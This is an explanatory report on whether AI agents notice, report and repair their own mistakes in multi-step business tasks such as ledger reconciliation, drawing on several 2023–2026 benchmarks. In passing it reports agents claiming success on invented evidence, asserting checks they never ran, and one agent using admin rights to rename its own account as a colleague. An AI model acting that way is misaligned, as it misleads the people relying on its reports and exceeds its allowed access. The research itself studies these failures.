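# Whether AI agents recognise their own mistakes in delegated business tasks, how they compare with human workers, and when they should escalate

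## What it means for an agent to recognise a mistake

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and uses it to choose the next action, until it ends the task. Businesses give agents multi-step jobs such as reconciling a ledger, screening supplier invoices or processing refunds. The agent changes records as it works, and an early wrong entry can distort many later ones before anyone checks. How much work a business can safely delegate therefore depends partly on how often the agent makes mistakes, and partly on whether it notices them, reports them truthfully, and repairs them or passes the case to a person.

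Errors are common in this kind of work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 160 tasks written by accounting experts, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the experts' grading criteria on average. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks on every one of eight attempts.

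### The loop and the trace

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles the user's request and other instructions into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model requests a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model instead replies with a message to the user, the run ends. So the model determines when the work is over, and nothing in the basic loop checks that the work is right. Earlier steps stay in the prompt, so a wrong conclusion at one step becomes part of the input to the next.

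In an invented example, a company tells an agent to match forty bank payments to its open supplier invoices. Two suppliers, Northgate Supplies and Northgate Services, have each sent an invoice for €4,800. At step 12, the agent posts the Northgate Supplies payment to Northgate Services' account. The accounting system accepts the entry because that account has an open invoice for the same amount. At step 19, the agent reaches the payment that went to Northgate Services, and the system reports that this supplier has no open invoice. The agent books the money as an advance payment and carries on. The total still agrees with the bank statement because it includes money posted to the wrong supplier. The agent then reports that all forty payments are matched. The Northgate Supplies invoice still shows as unpaid, and the company may well pay it twice.

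The trace is the time-ordered record of the agent's reasoning, actions and observed results in one run. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, write the trace up to step $t$ as

$$\tau_{\leq t} = (o_0, (r_1, a_1, o_1), \ldots, (r_t, a_t, o_t)),$$

where $o_0$ is what the agent sees at the start, $r$ its recorded reasoning, $a$ its action and $o$ the result that comes back. The agent chooses its next action from the goal and this history. In the Northgate case, the system's reply at step 19 is an observation, and it stays in the trace whatever the agent makes of it.

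An agent can end its trace by reporting success when the task has failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

### Errors and failures

An error is a wrong belief, output or state that arises during the work and that the agent may still be able to repair. A failure is a finished task whose result does not meet the request. The posting at step 12 is an error at once. It turns into a failure only when the agent ends the job with the posting still in place. The distinction comes from the engineering of dependable computer systems, and Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, carry it over to agents along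 with a further term, the fault, which is the candidate cause of an error. (Research on human work draws another line, between slips in carrying out a good plan and mistakes in the plan itself.)

An agent can complete a task despite errors it never corrects, and correcting every error that researchers find doesn't guarantee success. Duan and colleagues collected 1,259 traces of agents using websites and desktop software and marked 1,403 errors in them. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5, all older than the leading models of late 2026. Agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they recovered from every marked error, and 20.6% of the time when they recovered from none.

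### From error to repair

After an agent makes an error, evidence of it appears, as when the accounting system finds no open invoice for Northgate Services. The agent recognises the error when it says something is wrong or acts specifically to correct it. It reports the error, then either repairs it or escalates, which means passing the case to a human instead of acting on it. A repair must cover everything that was built on the error. In the Northgate case, the agent must reverse the false advance payment as well as the original posting. Self-correction means that the agent that made the error both recognises and repairs it without help from a person or another model.

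Recognition can fail at any stage, and an agent that has evidence of a mistake may not use it. Wang and colleagues had a Claude model annotate 95 failed runs, most of them from two multi-agent systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. In 68 of the runs, the trace contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 41 of those, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged, roughly as happened at step 19. Because the sample included only failed runs, these counts show where recognition fails in such runs, but not how often agents successfully recognise and correct their mistakes.

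Agents also skip links and still arrive at a correct state. In Duan and colleagues' study, agents recovered from 725 errors and visibly recognised 553 of them. In one case, an agent searching for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar at steps 3 and 4, noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8. The other 172 errors disappeared without any sign that the agent had recognised them. An agent that redid the whole matching from a fresh export could remove the Northgate error in this way. The ledger would be right, but no one would learn that the two names are easy to confuse.

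### Measuring detection

Suppose the agent rechecks 100 postings, 10 of which are wrong, and flags 15 as suspicious. Of those 15, six are wrong and nine are correct. Three measures describe this result.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall) | Share of the wrong postings that the agent flags | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| False alarm rate | Share of the correct postings that the agent flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
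| Precision | Share of the flagged postings that are wrong | 6 of 15, or 40% |

Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same agent reviews 1,000 postings and only 10 are wrong, it still catches six but now raises 99 false alarms, so its precision drops below 6%. A person checking the flags would open more than sixteen correct postings for each wrong one, even though the agent is no worse at telling them apart.

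Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can mislead in the other direction. In the batch of 100, the agent flags six wrong postings and leaves 81 correct ones alone, so it decides correctly on 87. An agent that flags nothing decides correctly on 90, even though it catches no mistakes. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) guards against this in a test where the system must flag supplier invoices that a human should stop. It gives the detection rate the same weight as accuracy, on the grounds that a missed bad invoice is the costly error in accounts payable.

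Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no. The usual measure for them is AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two wrong postings receive suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong posting scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct posting, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Halving every score would not change this figure, because AUROC measures only ranking. A detector can therefore rank cases well while its stated probabilities are far too high or too low.

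### What recognition is worth over fifty steps

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent errs on 1% of steps, the chance that a 50-step task contains no error is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605,$$

or about 60%. Now let the agent recognise 60% of its errors and repair 80% of those it recognises. It removes $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of its errors, so 0.52% of steps leave an error behind, and

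$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.52)^{50} = 0.9948^{50} \approx 0.771.$$

With repair, about 77% of tasks end with no uncorrected mistakes, although the agent errs just as often. It can also handle longer tasks, as the chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes falls below one half at 133 steps, compared with 69 without repair.

The 60% and 80% figures are illustrative, and measured recovery varies widely. In the traces of Duan and colleagues, agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports recovery from 18.74% of erroneous steps for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two tests of tool use over many turns. At the same assumed 1% error rate, an agent would finish about 80% of 50-step tasks with no unrecovered errors if it recovered from 54.8% of them, and about 67% if it recovered from 18.74%.

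The calculation leaves out false alarms, which can cancel the whole benefit. If the agent also raises a false alarm on 1% of its correct steps, and half of those alarms lead it to change a correct entry to a wrong one, the chance of finishing with no errors left drops back to 60%.

The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent and that they are repaired immediately. Measurements so far do not support these assumptions. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same formula, $p^t$ for $t$ steps at accuracy $p$, but finds that the accuracy of real models does not stay constant over a long task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. On this evidence, the formula overestimates success on long tasks.

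A direct test suggests that errors within a long task are not independent. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, work through chains of 20 linked subtasks in simulated web services. Multiplying the success rates on the single subtasks predicted that 41.4% of the chains would succeed, but 74.4% did, excluding two groups of chains with many tasks that no model passed. Part of the gap comes from lenient grading, since a chain could pass without a check of every intermediate step. The rest probably arises because a model that copes with the early part of a task tends to cope with the later part too. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and predicts that runs will split into those that go fine and those that go badly wrong.

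In Duan and colleagues' traces, agents typically recovered from an error in two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, but the slowest recovery took 78. Delay matters when an error can become irreversible, as when the second €4,800 leaves the bank. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. In their illustration, a clean run has a 3% chance per step of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance per step of failing irreversibly. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if contaminated runs cannot recover, compared with about 60% if they have a 25% chance per step of becoming clean again.

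### Other people's errors, one's own, and errors still to come

Recognising mistakes involves three separate abilities: finding errors in someone else's work, finding one's own errors, and knowing in advance that one is likely to be wrong. A good result on one is only weak evidence of ability in the others. An agent that screens supplier invoices looks for other people's errors, while the agent that posted the Northgate payment would have had to doubt its own entry.

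*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how much less often models correct an error when it is their own. Tsui planted the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and counted how often the model still reached the right result. His "blind spot" is the proportion of this success that disappears when the error is in the model's own answer. If a model gets 80 of 100 cases right when the error is the user's and 28 when the error is its own, the blind spot is $1 - 28/80 = 65\%$. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, and the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 was 41.4%. The effect was much smaller for errors that models had made naturally and left standing. When shown these errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and they may have lacked the knowledge to catch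 the rest.

To anticipate a mistake, an agent must judge whether it can do a task before there is any work to inspect. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks before they tried. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they would solve from those they would fail better than chance (AUROC above 0.5).

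Such an estimate must also be tied to either a single step or the whole job. At step 12, the agent might be sure of the current posting but doubtful about the job as a whole. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the probability that the entire run will succeed, because a long task usually has many valid routes, so "the correct next step" is poorly defined. Timing matters too, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) distinguishes detecting a failure after the run ends from predicting it early enough to intervene. An agent that doubts the Northgate match before posting can escalate it if the estimated chance that the match is right falls below a set threshold. If the agent discovers the error after posting, it has to reverse the entries and may need to ask the supplier for a refund.

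## How errors enter delegated work and go unnoticed

Besides making mistakes in its assigned task, such as posting a payment to the wrong supplier, an agent can damage parts of a document that the user never asked it to change and has little reason to check. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much of a document survives repeated editing by a language model. Its Microsoft Research test, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography and music notation.

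### The round-trip test

To check an edit, researchers normally need a correct version to compare it with, and an expert has to write one. DELEGATE-52 avoids that expense by pairing each instruction with another that undoes it. A model edits the document, and then a new session of the same model receives the result with the instruction to reverse the edit. A perfect model would return the original. If $s$ is the original document and $\hat{s}_{k/2}$ is the document after $k$ interactions, or $k/2$ round trips, the score is

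$$RS@k = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s}_{k/2}),$$

where sim is a similarity between 0 and 1. The main experiment chained ten round trips, so each document went through 20 interactions.

One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair of instructions, the model has to split the ledger into a file for each expense category, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. Other pairs involve converting the amounts to euros and back, or splitting the ledger by who received each reimbursement and merging it again. The prompt also contains five related documents that the model doesn't need, including the chart of accounts and the reimbursement policy, because workplace prompts often include irrelevant files.

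Suppose the model leaves out a $40 reimbursement when it writes the category files. The session that merges them works without the original ledger, so nothing in its input shows that a payment is missing. The next edit then starts from a merged ledger that is one transaction short. If a later session turns $1,200 into $2,100 in another entry, the ledger contains both errors from then on. It still looks normal, and no step produces an error message.

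The round trip measures what the document permanently loses, so it misses some wrong edits. If the model puts a travel expense in the food file but leaves the entry unchanged, the merge returns the expense to its proper place and the score doesn't fall. A bookkeeper who used the category files before the merge would have worked from wrong figures.

For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks two versions of a document into parts and compares them. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not affect it. General-purpose similarity measures were much worse at detecting such changes. Even GPT 5.4 agreed only moderately with the specialised programs when it compared the two versions.

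### Rare but large losses

The three best models lost an average of 25% over the 20 interactions, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. The table gives the scores of six models and the share of runs in which the document lost at least 10 points in a single round trip.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
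| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

In most fields, a score of 75% means serious damage to the document. The share of wrong lines can be more or less than a quarter, because some parts of a document count more towards the score than others.

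The losses don't build up evenly. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% after one round trip. At that rate, ten round trips would leave about 56% ($0.943^{10}$), but the model finished at 71.5%. Occasional round trips that lose 10 points or more account for between 81% and 97% of the total loss, depending on the model, while many others return the document almost intact. A user who checks a few edits, finds them clean and stops checking could easily miss one that does serious damage.

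Stronger models also make errors that are harder to notice. Weaker models' errors are mostly deletions, while the best models' errors are mostly incorrect changes to content they keep. A bookkeeper can catch a deleted transaction by counting the entries before and after, but the count stays the same when the model changes an amount.

These problems are hard to predict from short tests. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same score after two interactions but were 16 points apart after 20. GPT 5.4 also did worse on longer documents, finishing at 91.4% on those of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9% on those of about 10,000. The irrelevant files lowered its score in the main experiment from 77.8% to 71.5%. When Laban and colleagues extended the test to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits, GPT 5.4 fell below 60% and was still losing content.

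Python code is the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98% of the document, the level that Laban and colleagues count as ready for delegation. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on documents with a rigid, repetitive structure, which Laban and colleagues link to training on tasks whose results a program can check.

Ordinary software work is a harder test than reversible code edits, though, because requirements accumulate. *RepoTrace* (2026) followed DeepSeek-V4-Pro through successive rounds of changes to the same software. With a plain set-up, its pass rate on tests from earlier rounds fell from about 85% in round 2 to 15% in round 11. The rate stayed above 80% throughout when the model used a method for tracking requirements, so much of the decline was avoidable without a better model.

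Models released since the spring of 2026 don't seem to have DELEGATE-52 scores. They would probably score higher than earlier models, because scores rose from 14.7% for GPT 4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, which was released 16 months later.

### How much depends on the tools

In the main experiment, the model rewrote the whole document at every step, so it could introduce an error in any line. An agent with tools could change only the lines that need changing. Laban and colleagues tested this with four GPT models in a basic harness, a program that runs the model in a loop and lets it read files, write files and run code. After 20 interactions, the models scored an average of 6 points lower with tools than without them. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without.

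The software developer Simon Willison objected to this result in a Hacker News discussion of the paper, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. He argued that frequent users already know that passing a long text through a model corrupts it, and that a tool that reads or writes a whole file only adds a step to the same process. The agents could have made small replacements by running code, but GPT 4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. For most of the rest, they wrote the files out themselves.

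Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* concedes much of the objection. It says that the harness is simplified and unlike those in production, and that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test that does not measure whether users get their tasks done. It adds that production systems can reduce the losses with checking loops and specialised tools, but gives no figures for the reduction.

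Copying alone is probably not the main source of errors with a strong model. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), models passed a text along a chain, each restating it for the next. Strong models barely distorted it, losing only 0.4 points of content over six handovers even in free prose, the one format that drifted steadily. The paper concludes that a collapse requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. This fits the pattern in DELEGATE-52, where GPT 5.2 handled local changes to the text much better than splitting, merging and classifying, all of which the Hack Club task involves.

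Evidence that better harnesses help is mixed. *A Strong Harness Narrows the Model Gap* (2026) tested models on converting legislative documents into a structured format. Adding one tool greatly improved strong models' results, but a weak model gained almost nothing until the harness also divided the work into parts. In accounting, Benchek and colleagues ran eight models under two harnesses and found an average difference of 1.2 points. Only Grok 4.5 gained clearly, by 7.5 points. Neither study tested a long series of edits to one document, so they don't show how much of the 25% loss a good harness would prevent.

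Later agents built for document editing still make errors. *WordEval* (2026) tested eight of them on edits in Microsoft Word, checking whether they made the edit correctly and left the rest of the document intact. Many struggled even with single edits, and the strongest scored lower when a task combined several. The documents were artificial, so the scores do not measure how often such an agent would damage an ordinary report.

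### Early errors and late symptoms

DELEGATE-52 compares documents and does not examine the steps in an agent's run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces when errors begin and when they become visible in coding agents' runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a command line. The agents ran on seven models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each run, and two people then read the whole trace and decided the final labels.

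Researchers marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs. The decisive error is the one that led to the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never got back on track. The first symptom is the earliest visible sign that something is wrong.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page of the site there. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program reported that the folder was not a repository.

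In failed runs, the decisive error occurred at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first symptom at about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median gap between error and lock-in within a run was only one step, even though the two medians are about five steps apart. (The difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.) In 39% of the runs, the agent had no steps in which to correct the error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

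Zhao and colleagues identified lock-in in hindsight, by observing that the agents did not recover after that point. Recovery may still have been possible in some runs, for example with a better agent or if a person had stepped in.

In 57.9% of the runs, the decisive error was that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it already had. In 32.8%, the agent lacked the necessary knowledge or ability, and in the remaining 9.4%, something outside its control blocked it. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption. For example, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a message that `sudo`, a program that grants administrator rights, was not installed. It assumed that it lacked permission to create the required folder and created it somewhere else.

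The Northgate posting follows the same course, with an unchecked assumption about the supplier and then seven steps before anything looks odd.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether a second model watching a run would notice failure sooner. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of 600 runs, half of which failed, and asked whether failure was already locked in. When the monitor raised an alarm, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when it knew just the name of the task. Adding the task's requirements raised this to 28.8%. The gain was largest where the agent had ignored a requirement, from 3% to 22%, because a monitor can't detect a breach of a requirement it doesn't know about. Even so, it rarely gave advance warning, flagging fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

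Successful runs also contained errors, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one. Visible error signals appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal before lock-in in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on seeing one. Timing may explain part of the gap, because in many failed runs the first signal came after lock-in, so the agent could not have responded in time.

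Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in, the point at which a run was lost. In another 24%, the agent recognised that something was wrong but kept trying to fix the wrong thing, typically for 21 more steps, and in some runs it claimed success based on evidence it had invented.

### Contradicting evidence that agents leave unused

Symptoms of an error can come too late, but traces often contain evidence of the error much earlier. Wang and colleagues describe a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had an administrator's login to the company chat, so it was able to open the user administration page and rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and waited.

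For the remaining 81 turns, the agent reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the false name. The agent did not use either of the two observations in the trace that could have revealed the mistake. The run changed only two things outside the agent, the account's name and a message, and checking either would have ended the wait. Resetting the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name.

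That run, from a separate collection, illustrates what Wang and colleagues looked for in their 95 failed runs. In the 88 from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, errors began a median of 18% of the way through, or around step 9 of a 50-step run. The failure became visible a median of two thirds of the run later. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in coding, with the decisive error about a quarter of the way through.

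Wang and colleagues sorted the origins of the errors into seven kinds.

| Origin | What went wrong | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The agent chose wrongly although it had adequate information | 42% |
| Fabrication | The agent asserted a fact, result or check that it had never obtained | 26% |
| Integration | The agent misread or dropped something in its input | 11% |
| Coordination | One agent passed garbled or wrong information to another | 8% |
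| Interface | A tool or its connection to the agent failed | 7% |
| Specification | The original instructions were defective | 4% |
| Environment | An outside system caused the error | 1% |

Fabrication includes cases where an agent passed a placeholder, such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY", to a tool that then reported success. Most coordination errors occurred in CaptainAgent, where a managing agent sometimes gave its team a garbled version of the user's question or a different question altogether. The team could then answer carefully and still fail, because no member had seen the original question.

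Contradicting evidence appeared before the failure in 72% of the runs, and in 88% of those, agents did not act on it. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 32 of the 68 runs with such evidence, the evidence was already present when the error entered the work.

An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. No response completely removed the error, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents replanned their next action but kept the false belief behind it, and the same problem returned in another form. In the Northgate case, the equivalent would be rebooking the unexplained €4,800 under a different heading without asking where the earlier payment went.

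The absence of any complete repair in a sample of failed runs is weak evidence that agents can't repair their errors, because an agent that fully repairs its error will often succeed and so be left out of the sample. In Zhao and colleagues' successful runs, agents did repair errors.

The labels should also be read with some caution because Wang and colleagues have no measure of how far human annotators would agree with Claude's. They did compare the origins Claude identified with the decisive steps that people had already marked in the 88 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of these runs. Claude placed the origin later than the decisive step in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption before an agent acted on it.

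The tasks were mostly questions to answer and programs to write in sandboxes, closed environments where mistakes cannot reach other systems. None of the runs tested what happens when an agent posts to a live ledger or sends money. A live accounting system may reject a bad entry that a sandbox would accept, but it may also accept one and make it permanent.

Sometimes the false result came from the program surrounding the agents. In 25 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the original collection, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators attributed 21 of these failures to some other agent. A business that reads only the final answer could not tell such a crash from an answer an agent had produced.

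### When a model's own errors lead to more

An uncorrected error can also make later, unrelated errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more errors when its context (the text it reads before it answers) contains its own earlier errors. The Northgate agent books a false advance payment at step 19 because it relies on the wrong posting at step 12. With self-conditioning, the wrong posting would also make the agent more likely to mismatch an unrelated payment at step 30.

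The experiment used a task simple enough to separate the two effects. The model was given a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the totals are 12 and then 7. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

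Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, which might have been because the conversation was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the latest value correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the altered history gave the total after "apple" as 20 and "grape" was worth −5, the correct answer after "grape" was 15.

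The large models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Greater model size solved the problem of accuracy falling in long conversations, but not the effect of earlier errors. The paper suggests that earlier errors have this effect because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong answer is a likely continuation of a series of wrong answers.

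When Qwen3 models were set to reason step by step before answering, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training rewards correct results, which may make them less influenced by the preceding text. Their recorded reasoning also did not refer back to earlier answers. The leading models now reason before they act, so this form of self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem than it was for the 2025 models that answered directly.

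It is less clear whether self-conditioning persists in realistic work. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases in GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% in WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% in ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). However, they identified these cases by searching for descriptions of agents repeating their mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it never dropped a bad plan. Errors in the conversation also cannot explain the losses in DELEGATE-52, where every edit began in a new session and the errors survived in the document itself.

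Removing old turns from the context reduced the effect. That works for a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but an agent that no longer had a record of its earlier postings might pay an invoice twice. The researchers also told the models to recheck the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but then ran out of room for the extra text, and their performance collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors during the recheck.

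## Whether a model can find errors by rereading its own reasoning

The Northgate agent could reread its work for mistakes before reporting that all forty payments are matched. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no new information, such as a tool result or a person's comment. It takes little extra computation and needs no second system, but the model can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

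### Early results, 2023 to 2024

In the best-known early test, models became less accurate when they reviewed their own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, for up to two rounds. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, which contains grade-school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Each cell gives accuracy for the first answer, then after one and two reviews.

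| Model | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% → 75.1% → 74.7% | 75.8% → 38.1% → 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% → 91.5% → 89.0% | 82.0% → 79.5% → 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% → 88.0% → 90.0% | 84.0% → 81.5% → 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0% → 43.5% → 36.5% | 64.0% → 37.5% → 36.5% |

GPT-3.5 probably fell so far on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer makes it more likely to choose another one. Earlier studies that reported large gains used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the answer was right. With the key, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on the same questions. A model that gets another try whenever it is wrong will improve even if it can't recognise a mistake.

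Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first wrong step in each, if there was one. In one solution, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at step 4. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases. People without special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were.

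To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 which step was wrong and had it write a different one and continue from there. On problems about objects that change places, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected 20.4%. Across the five kinds of task, random restarts achieved between 29% and 59% of the gain from restarting at the known error, so a good part of the apparent skill at repair comes from trying again.

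Later work mostly confirms that knowing where the error is matters. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that correction succeeded two to four times as often when the model restarted from before its first error as when it kept the part containing the error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models had trouble locating errors in students' solutions even when given a correct solution for comparison. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) seems to contradict this, since hints about the error's location made all three of its models do worse. However, a model generated those hints, and some may have pointed to the wrong step.

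Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone produces self-correction in general tasks. Self-correction worked when the model had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running code, or had been trained for it at large scale. It also worked on a few tasks that suit it unusually well, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time.

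### When a review helps

Whether a review pays off depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change in accuracy as

$$\Delta = (1 - A)R - AH,$$

where $A$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that the review puts right, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose that 39 of the Northgate agent's 40 postings are right. Even if the review is certain to repair the wrong one, spoiling a single correct posting cancels the gain. The formula also shows what the answer key did in the early studies, which was to set $H$ to zero.

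Zhang measured these rates for 29 open models on three tests. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell by about one percentage point, because 89% of its answers had been right at first. On GSM8K, the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% because it had so many wrong answers to correct. More forceful instructions to change the answer on BoolQ added more errors than corrections.

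Newer commercial models do better, especially where an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested models on satisfiability problems, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after it reviewed its answers, and it changed no correct answer to a wrong one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

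On multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. It changed 38% of its correct answers. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 84.0% to 85.1%. Gains tended to be larger on BBEH tasks whose answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

Stav and colleagues didn't compare review with other uses of the same computation, so some of the gain may come simply from a second attempt. Such a comparison can change the conclusion. When Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers, accuracy on GSM8K reached 83.0% with nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

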